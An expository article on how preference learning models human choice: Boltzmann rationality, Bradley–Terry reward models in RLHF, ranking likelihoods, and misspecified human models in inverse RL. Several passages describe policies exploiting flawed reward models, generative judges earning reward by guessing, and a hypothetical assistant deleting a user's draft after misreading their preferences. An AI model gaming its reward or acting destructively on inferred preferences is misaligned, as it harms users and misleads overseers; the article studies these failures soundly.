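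Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee past a laptop, and a person can leave it alone or push it 5 or 10 centimetres further away. One hypothesis is that more distance is always better, so the three resulting trajectories are worth 0, 1 and 2. The other is that 5 centimetres is ideal and going further wastes time, so they are worth 0, 1 and 0. The person pushes the arm 5 centimetres. The probability of this is e / (1 + e + e²) = 0.24 under the first hypothesis and e / (1 + e + 1) = 0.58 under the second. The probability of the second hypothesis therefore rises from 50% to 70%, because someone who wanted more distance would probably have pushed the arm 10 centimetres.

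An older approach treats the push as an improvement, so the only options are the original trajectory and the new one. The push then has a probability of 0.73 under both hypotheses, so the robot learns nothing about which is right. What the robot learns therefore depends partly on the option set, which the designer has to guess for implicit choices like this one.

A learner combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind of feedback. This assumes that, given the reward function, one piece of feedback does not affect another. Jeon and colleagues also let a robot choose the kind of feedback it expected to be most informative. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. They suggested that the person's choice of feedback is also informative, since someone who uses the off switch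 has decided that a gentle push would not be enough.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential with a maximum-entropy argument about a person who settles for an option that is good enough. The shortfall of average reward from the maximum determines β. In the example with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.425 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.15 to β = 2. The resulting softmax is not equivalent to such settling, which Herbert Simon called satisficing, although Jeon and colleagues describe it that way. Someone who accepts anything above a threshold might choose evenly among the acceptable options and never pick the others, whereas a softmax favours the better options even among the acceptable ones and gives every option some chance of being chosen.

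### Axioms for an artificial agent

Designers also use the softmax as a policy for artificial agents. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, asked which principles would lead to this policy. Pitis starts from expected utility theory, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent with consistent preferences values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. The log-sum-exp appears to break this rule. With Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, a softmax policy at β = 1 earns 1.575 on average, but the soft Bellman equation values the state at 2.41. The difference of 0.83 is the policy's entropy.

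Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. The averaging rule applies to events the environment determines, such as whether the bridge is open, while other principles apply where the agent selects an action. The axioms are as follows.

- **Expected utility.** Preferences over lotteries between fixed plans obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- **Dynamic consistency.** The ranking of two plans that begin with the same action matches the ranking of what follows it.
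- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their Q-values. The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- **Monotonicity.** Better actions get higher probability, and improving an action never lowers the value of the state.

With at least three actions, and future rewards discounted, these axioms hold if and only if the agent follows a softmax policy and the soft Bellman equation for some positive β. (The theorem also assumes that the agent averages over chance events in the same way when further choices follow them.)

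The need for three actions comes from the first half of the independence axiom. Let ψ(d) now stand for the odds between two actions whose Q-values differ by d. With actions a, b and c, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. So ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). With only two actions this constraint doesn't apply, and any increasing link function will do. Thurstone's normal curve, for instance, gives odds of 5.3 to 1 for a gap of 1 and 43 to 1 for a gap of 2, but with three actions the odds for a gap of 2 would have to be 5.3², or about 28 to 1. Luce's axiom allowed any positive scale values, but here the exponential form is a restriction because Q-values are defined independently of the choice probabilities.

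The second half of the axiom produces the entropy bonus. In the example, removing the best action lowers the value of the state from 2.41 to 1.31, a loss of 1.09. The probability of choosing that action is 1 − exp(−1.09) = 0.665. Pitis acknowledges that this assumption is strong and that much of the proof depends on it.

Luce offered his axiom as a description of human choice, which an experiment could refute. Pitis uses the axioms as requirements for designing an agent. If people violate them, as they would with a pony and two bicycles, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't support using a softmax as the likelihood of human choices. Pitis also proves that an agent's actual return never falls as β rises, so once learning is over, a designer who cares only about return has no reason to prefer a softmax to always taking the best action. The axioms suit a designer who values the ability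 to choose for its own sake, and Pitis assumes that value without arguing for it.

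## From 2017: Reward models trained on human comparisons

Jeon and colleagues' formula covers many kinds of feedback, but developers of large neural networks have relied mostly on comparisons between two options. People can often recognise a behaviour they could not demonstrate, and choosing between two examples takes only a few seconds. In these systems a neural network computes the utilities, in place of McFadden's short list of weights, but the choice rule is still the Bradley–Terry model.

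### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without the reward function such agents normally learn from. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The person could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or answer "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data.

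A neural network predicts a reward for every moment of a clip, and the clip's utility is the sum of those rewards. If the two sums are R_1 and R_2, then

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(R_1) / (exp(R_1) + exp(R_2)).

Because a clip's predicted rewards are added together, a judgment about the whole clip can train the network's predictions for single moments. When a person prefers clip 1, training raises the predicted rewards in clip 1 and lowers those in clip 2. After many comparisons, the moments that repeatedly appear in preferred clips have the highest predicted rewards. Meanwhile, the agent trains to maximise the predicted reward, and its latest behaviour supplies new clips to compare.

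Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the probability of preferring clip 1 becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(R_1 − R_2). They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however different the clips are. If one clip is better by 5 units, the probability of picking the worse one is 0.7% under the plain Bradley–Terry model and 5.6% under the modified one.

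People spent between half an hour and five hours on each task, making 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On the eight robot tasks, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on the seven Atari games were mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a standard agent trained on the real score, because people gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead, while the score rises only when the agent overtakes. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

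The method also worked for tasks that had no existing reward function. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright.

The labels recorded the contractors' own preferences only in a limited sense. For the one-legged robot's ordinary task, the experimenters instructed them to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. The utility was therefore largely the experimenters' goal, and an inconsistent answer was mostly a mistake in applying it. Treating noise as error is much easier to defend here than when annotators judge whether an answer is tactful.

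Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, but the predicted reward then captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies. A likelihood fitted to early clips can be accurate for those clips but badly wrong about the agent's later behaviour.

### The loss and its gradient

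For language models, the options are whole answers. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) describes the usual reward model design. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the last word into a single number, the score.

Write r_w for the score of the answer the annotator preferred and r_l for the score of the other one. With β fixed at 1, the Bradley–Terry probability of the label is σ(r_w − r_l), and the loss is its negative logarithm:

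L = −ln σ(r_w − r_l).

Let d = r_w − r_l. Since σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the loss equals ln(1 + exp(−d)), and its derivative is

dL/dd = −exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d)) = −(1 − σ(d)).

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the network's parameters is

∇L = −(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) · (∇r_w − ∇r_l).

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The weight 1 − σ(d) is the probability the model gave to the opposite label, so labels that the model gave low probability have the most influence. McFadden's gradient, the chosen option's features minus the expected features, reduces to the same expression when there are two options and the score is linear in the features.

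| Score gap d | Probability of the label | Loss | Weight | Weight if 10% of answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.347 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.601 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 0.107 |

With a gap of 0.5, the model already scores the chosen answer higher, and the label changes the scores only a little. With a gap of −2, the model scores the other answer higher, and the label has more than twice the weight. The last column uses Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers. A label that contradicts a gap of 5 has almost full weight under the plain loss but only about a ninth of that under theirs, because under their model such a label is probably a random answer. The later language-model papers use the plain loss, so a careless click on an easy pair has a large effect on the scores.

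Lambert points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging. For the person who picked A seven times out of ten, the average log-probability of the choices is highest at a gap d of 0.85, as before. The average probability of the choices is 0.7σ(d) + 0.3(1 − σ(d)), or 0.3 + 0.4σ(d), which keeps rising as d grows. Training a model to maximise that average would push its predicted probability of A towards 1 and lose all information about how strong the preference is.

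The weight also never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing apart the two scores of a pair that annotators judge only once. Sharing one network among all pairs and stopping early both limit this. According to Lambert, developers most commonly make only one pass through the data.

### From summaries to instructions

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied this loss to summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a policy to score well under that model, with a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

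Length accounts for some of the improvement. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for it, the win rate of their larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, fell by about five percentage points to about 65%. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was also biased toward long summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

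They also measured the effect of optimizing a policy too strongly for the reward model's scores. As they relaxed the KL penalty, the summaries improved and then got worse, and eventually higher scores correlated with lower human preference. The reward model had been trained on a fairly narrow range of summaries, and the policy was now producing summaries outside that range.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations and rankings, and the reward model's training set contained 33,000 prompts. To get more out of each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues showed the contractors between four and nine answers and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. For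 each prompt the loss is

L = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) · Σ ln σ(r_w − r_l),

where the sum runs over all the pairs in the ranking. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

At first they shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each answer appears in K − 1 pairs, so the network was trained on the same text repeatedly. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also required less computation because the network scores each answer once instead of once per pair.

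Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. These results compare complete training procedures, including the demonstrations, and don't test whether the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the contractors' choices.

Agreement between annotators roughly indicates how noisy their choices are. In the summary project, the hired annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and contractors in a separate group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of other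 contractors with 69.6% accuracy.

When people agree only 72.6% of the time, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs, so 72.4% may not be close to the limit. Suppose the annotators are interchangeable and each picks the better answer 83.6% of the time on every pair. Two of them then agree on 0.836² + 0.164² = 72.6% of pairs, but a model that always picked the better answer would match 83.6% of labels. If instead 45.2% of pairs are obvious and the rest are toss-ups, agreement is again 72.6%, but no model could match more than 72.6% of labels. Repeated judgments of the same pairs would help distinguish these cases.

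### Rankings as repeated choices

Splitting a ranking into pairs is convenient, but the pairs are not independent. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has no choice about A and C. The Plackett–Luce model gives a likelihood for the whole ranking instead. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best answer by a softmax over all K, sets it aside, picks the best of the remainder, and so on:

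P(ranking) = Π_k exp(r_(k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r_(j)),

where r_(k) is the score of the answer in k-th place.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking the three answers in that order is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Multiplying the three pair probabilities gives 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. These pair products add up to only 0.873 across all six possible rankings, so the split loss is not the negative logarithm of a proper likelihood for rankings. The remaining 13% is the probability of cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

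Splitting a ranking into pairs still leads to the right answer, because in the Plackett–Luce model the probability that A ranks above B is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability that the split loss assumes, whatever else is in the set. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that estimates from both the split loss and the full Plackett–Luce likelihood converge to the true weights when scores are linear in known features. The full likelihood is more precise in large samples.

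The table uses their variance formulas to show how many independent comparisons give the same precision as one ranking. It assumes that the answers are about equally good and that the Plackett–Luce model is correct.

| Answers ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth when split into pairs | Worth under the full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

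Splitting a ranking of four answers into pairs loses 6% of its information, and splitting a ranking of nine loses about 12%. Most of the apparent data is redundant whether or not the ranking is split, since the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine contain about as much information as eleven or twelve separate judgments.

This calculation leaves out an advantage of the split loss, which is that it needs the Bradley–Terry formula to hold only for pairs. The full likelihood also needs the softmax to hold for larger sets. If the noise were mirror-image Gumbel, for example, the pairs in a ranking would still follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the split loss would still converge to the right weights, but the full likelihood generally would not. This robustness seems worth a small loss of precision.

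### A constant for every prompt

Comparisons determine the reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that the likelihood determines a unique reward function only if the reward of some reference action is already known. For a chatbot, this would require an answer with a known reward for every prompt.

Policy training can usually ignore this gap. With a KL penalty of weight τ, Zeng and colleagues' formula for the best policy is

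π(y | x) = π_0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Σ_y′ π_0(y′ | x) · exp(r(x, y′)/τ),

where x is the prompt, y an answer and π_0 the reference policy. If every score for prompt x goes up by c, both the numerator and the denominator grow by a factor of exp(c/τ), and the policy stays the same.

The constant does matter when developers compare scores across prompts. If they build a training set by keeping only answers that score above zero, they will discard good answers to prompts with low constants and keep bad answers to prompts with high ones. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' demonstrations. Neither shift prevents this problem, because it changes every score by the same amount while the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

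Christiano and colleagues compared clips of equal length, so adding a constant, such as 1, to the reward at every moment would not have affected any comparison. But it can change what an agent learns. In a game that can end early, adding 1 would teach the agent to keep playing as long as possible, and subtracting 1 would teach it to finish quickly. Their agents did not face this problem because the researchers had removed early endings so that they could not reveal what the task was.

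### Scores measured in units of noise

The likelihood depends only on the product β(u_A − u_B), so a reward model trained with β set to 1 learns the utility gap multiplied by the annotators' true β.

Suppose A is worth one unit more than B to every annotator. Hurried annotators with β = 1 produce a score gap of 1, and careful annotators with β = 2 produce a gap of 2. Let the reference policy give the two answers equal probability, and let τ be 0.5. When the choice is between only these two answers, the policy trained on the hurried annotators' scores chooses A 88% of the time, and the one trained on the careful annotators' scores chooses it 98% of the time. The policies differ only because the hurried annotators' choices are noisier.

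If the noise is the same for every prompt, developers can compensate by adjusting τ, since doubling both the scores and τ gives the same policy. But no single value of τ can correct for noise that varies between prompts. If people find medical answers harder to judge than jokes, for example, the gaps between medical scores will be too small relative to the gaps between joke scores, and the policy will change too little on medical questions. The scale of the scores has no effect when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

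Some training algorithms discard both the constant and the scale. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO, in which a model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Applied to reward-model scores, this would remove the prompt's constant and any error in its scale. It would also remove real information, because a prompt whose answers are nearly equally good would have as much influence as one whose answers differ greatly in quality.

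### How far the guarantees reach

Zhu and colleagues' convergence result says how quickly the estimates improve. Suppose the true score is a weighted sum of m known features and n people each make one comparison. With probability at least 1 − δ, the typical error in the estimated score gaps, over the pairs that people compared, is at most

C · √((m + ln(1/δ)) / n)

for some constant C. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The constant grows quickly with the range of possible scores, and raising the largest possible score from 2 to 5 makes the bound about 16 times larger. When one answer is far better than the other, almost everyone chooses it, and the choices show very little about the exact size of the gap.

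The bound covers only the kinds of differences that appear in the data. If no two compared answers differed in whether they cited a source, the comparisons contain no information about the value of citations. Maximizing the score will lead a policy to answers that differ in ways the comparisons don't cover. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are.

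Zhu and colleagues address this problem with a pessimistic learner. It collects all the weights reasonably consistent with the data, evaluates each policy under whichever of those weights are worst for it, and picks the policy that scores highest. In the same four-action example, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This exact procedure is impractical for a large neural network, but they argue that the penalty in InstructGPT's training has a similar effect because it keeps the policy close to answers that the data cover.

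*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that with a KL penalty of weight τ, the learner can use the plain estimates without pessimism. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy never makes any answer more than exp(1/τ) times as likely as the reference policy does, so it cannot put all its probability on one overrated answer. To come within ε of the best penalised policy, the learner needs a number of comparisons that grows like 1/ε, whereas under Zhu and colleagues' bound it grows like 1/ε². Reducing ε tenfold therefore takes ten times the data instead of a hundred times.

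The two results don't conflict, because Zhu and colleagues' failing policy had no penalty. Wu and colleagues measure success by a target that includes the penalty. The protection weakens as the penalty does, with the limit on the ratio rising from 2.7 at τ = 1 to about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Both sets of guarantees for the Bradley–Terry model also assume that people choose according to it and that the true reward is among the functions the learner considers. If either assumption is false, more data would not correct the problem.

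### What developers use in 2026

Lambert writes that most preference tuning of language models and other AI systems still uses Bradley–Terry models. Some of this tuning fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert also notes that much of the leading research is hidden inside large companies, so the claim about Bradley–Terry models is more certain for published practice than for the newest commercial models.

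Preference tuning is now a smaller part of the training process. In Lambert's account, developers first fine-tune a model on instructions, then use preferences mainly to shape its style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and use automatically checked rewards to improve its performance on problems with verifiable answers. A related approach trains a network to predict whether a solution is correct, using solutions that someone has individually marked right or wrong, so it needs no comparisons. Neither automatic checking nor this network is an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model for matters of tone or taste.

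Ordinal reward models are a more direct alternative to the Boltzmann model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry loss a standard component of reward models that output a single score, but objects that this score has no absolute meaning. Its alternative gives each answer a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Suppose A gets ratings of 3, 2 and 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B gets them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A's rating is higher 57% of the time, B's is higher 13% of the time, and they tie 30% of the time. If A is the preferred answer, training maximises the probability that A's rating is higher, which also pushes the ratings apart to reduce ties.

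Comparisons show only which answer should rate higher, so no choice of loss function could recover a zero point for these ratings from comparisons alone. To address this, the paper adds labels that mark some answers as good, normal or bad.

Generative reward models are language models that write a critique of the answers before giving a verdict. The ordinal paper compares its method with a Bradley–Terry model and a generative model that DeepSeek trained. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts on four benchmarks.

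| Model | Reward Bench | PPE-P | PPE-C | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 27 billion parameters | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Generative, 27 billion parameters | 86.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Ordinal, 32 billion parameters | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |

The ordinal model has the best average, but it also differs in size and base model, so the loss function may not be the reason. The ranking also changes from one benchmark to the next. The Bradley–Terry model has the highest PPE-P score in the paper's main comparison but the second-lowest RMB score. None of the three approaches is clearly best on these figures.

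Wang and colleagues at Alibaba report that the mainstream way to train generative reward models is reinforcement learning on preference labels. The model gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. This maximises the average probability of a match, not the average log-probability, so Lambert's point about logarithms applies. If people prefer A seven times out of ten, the model gets the most reward by always choosing A, and its verdicts no longer show how strong the preference was.

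A model can also earn the reward by guessing, since there are only two possible verdicts. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the models' critiques with human-written ones. In cases where the model's verdict was right, the critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a smaller model trained specifically to judge answers. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded critiques for resembling the human ones, the models' verdicts became more accurate.

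## From 2018: When people do not choose as the model says

If people choose as the Boltzmann model describes, the better option is always the likelier choice, so a learner can identify it with enough data despite their mistakes. But many human errors tend to go in the same direction each time. For example, people underestimate how long work will take, give too much weight to the near future and misjudge probabilities. A learner that collects more of these choices becomes more confident in the wrong reward.

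### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to infer people's biases along with their values, which would be a natural remedy. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly cannot rule out any reward function, because one can define a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

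Suppose a woman orders fish whenever she eats out. She may like fish best and order what she likes, she may not care what she eats and order fish out of habit, or she may hate fish and always order what she hates most. All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and each can be extended to fit whatever she orders next.

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Absurd pairs score very well on this measure. For example, one pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and its planner maximises immediate reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, and this one contains little more, so no pair that fits can be much simpler. Another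 pair combines the opposite of the person's true reward with a planner that minimises reward. It fits as well as the correct pair, and its program is only slightly longer.

These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann argued informally, but did not prove, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons was that a sensible account has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.

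They concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as roughly rational, which no observation can supply. One of these is that β is positive. Reversing the sign of β and of every utility leaves all the probabilities in the Boltzmann formula unchanged, so only an assumption rules out the woman who orders what she hates. Few people would object to that assumption, but it is harder to say how much more an observer has to assume.

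### Learning the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for noise cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish sooner and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish later and overestimated it. Assuming the wrong bias could be worse than assuming only noise. An observer who attributed the delay to a bias toward immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an AI assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

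Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner from data under weaker assumptions than the Boltzmann model's. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version, the observer also knew the person's reward function for some of the tasks. In the other, they first trained the network to plan optimally, which builds in the assumption that people are close to optimal.

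The simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones. Each type also had a noisy version that chose by a softmax. The table shows the reward an optimal planner could earn using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

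| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Easily tempted, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| **Average of all twelve** | **67.0** | **79.7** | **89.5** | **86.4** |

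On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption, but the network planned imprecisely. For the optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact planning algorithm raised the score to 98.1%. This gain was larger than the usual gain from learning the bias.

When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal starting point from the second version, its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. Yet the altered version better predicted what the demonstrators would do when the walls of the grid moved. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions, compared with 63.6% for the original. It had learned a planner and rewards that together explained the behaviour well, but the rewards bore almost no relation to the demonstrators' true rewards, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. Accurate prediction of choices is therefore weak evidence that a learner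 has found the right reward.

### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied how far real behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the learner draws the wrong conclusions. By one of their standards, the inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can meet this standard despite many kinds of departure, but one that assumes optimal behaviour cannot meet it under any.

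In the Boltzmann formula, an action's probability rises with its Q-value, so a learner that fits the model gives the highest Q-value in each state to the action the person takes most often. If that action is the best one, the inferred optimal policy is correct, however the person divides the remaining choices. For example, suppose someone picks the best of three actions 50% of the time and the other two 30% and 20% of the time. These frequencies might not match a softmax of the person's true Q-values, but the learner would still infer the right action.

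A stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner that assumes the wrong β still meets this standard, as expected, since changing β is equivalent to rescaling the reward.

However, none of the standard models allows for a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the effects of actions. Suppose someone can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 one step later. On reflection, the person would endorse a discount factor of 0.9, which makes waiting worth 1.8. But they act on a discount factor of 0.4, which makes waiting worth only 0.8, so at β = 1 they take the immediate reward 55% of the time. An observer who assumes 0.9, and knows that the immediate reward is 1, will infer that the later reward is 0.89, since 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.8. A policy that maximises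 this inferred reward never waits, and more data would not change that. Rust met the same problem when Zurcher's decisions implied very different running costs depending on how far ahead he was looking.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases that make the error arbitrarily large. This can happen with rare choices. If a bias leads someone to pick the worse of two options once in a thousand choices instead of once in a million, their choice probabilities change by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the inferred gap in utility falls from 13.8 to 6.9.

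Hong and colleagues also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, and they checked this on control tasks with simulated and human data. A similar bound holds for two options when neither is rarely chosen. If each gets at least 10% of the choices, an error of one percentage point in the choice probability changes the inferred reward gap by at most about 0.11. A slightly wrong model therefore distorts the inferred gap much less when the choice is close than when it is obvious.

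### When a known bias helps

If an observer knows exactly how someone is biased, the bias can make it easier to infer that person's reward. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true one. They created each kind by altering the Bellman equation. For example, a short-sighted person has a lower discount factor, and an optimist exaggerates the probability of good outcomes.

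The first experiments used small random decision problems with 64 candidate reward functions. For every kind of irrationality tested except one based on prospect theory, which covers loss aversion, an observer who knew the bias learned more from a person with some degree of it than from a perfectly rational person. Boltzmann noise helped because perfectly consistent choices reveal only a ranking.

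A driving simulation illustrates the reason. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if she cares little about speed but swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot. With four candidate reward functions, guessing at random gives the true one a probability of 25%. Watching the seven-step driver barely changed that probability, while watching the three-step driver raised it to about 50% (a geometric average).

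The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider the large one. The Boltzmann observer infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

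An observer that knew the type of a person's bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. So, often, did an observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. The first result is encouraging because psychologists know much more about which biases people have than about how strongly a given person has them. But each simulated person had only one bias, of a kind the observer could specify, and real people have several at once.

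### Choosing β when people are biased

A simpler approach keeps the Boltzmann model and adjusts only β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β by asking people to pursue a reward function the experimenters had chosen, then used the estimate to infer unknown rewards.

In their simulations, overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. They partly explained this by proving that a choice worse than the best option by g has probability at most exp(−βg) under the true reward. A single mistake can therefore lead a learner with a high β to almost rule out the true reward.

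Suppose a robot does not know whether a person cares about a rug. If they do, a route around the rug is worth one unit more than a route across it. If they don't, it is worth one unit less, because it is longer. The person does care, but clicks on the route across the rug by accident. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes β = 1 then gives a 27% probability to the person caring, while one that assumes β = 5 gives it 0.7%. The robot can next drag a muddy crate across the rug, which gains 1 if the person doesn't care and loses 10 if they do. The robot that assumes β = 1 leaves the crate where it is, while the one that assumes β = 5 drags it across the rug.

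A β that is too low makes a learner draw conclusions more slowly but does not mislead it, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side.

This is consistent with the theorem that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies correct, because the theorem assumes the learner has an exact description of the person's behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had five pieces of feedback and was restricted to reward functions of a fixed size, so it could not make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. A large reward model can rescale its scores freely, so the overall level of β matters less, but the relative reliability of different comparisons still matters.

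Fitting β also helped with some biases that don't resemble Boltzmann noise. In one simulation, people were short-sighted and cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. On a scale where 0 matches the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random, regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases exactly.

Fitting β brought no improvement for optimistic people. The best value varied a lot between reward functions, and for extreme optimists no reward function fitted the behaviour well. The model fitted extremely short-sighted people almost perfectly, but it did so with every candidate reward function, so their behaviour could not show which one was true.

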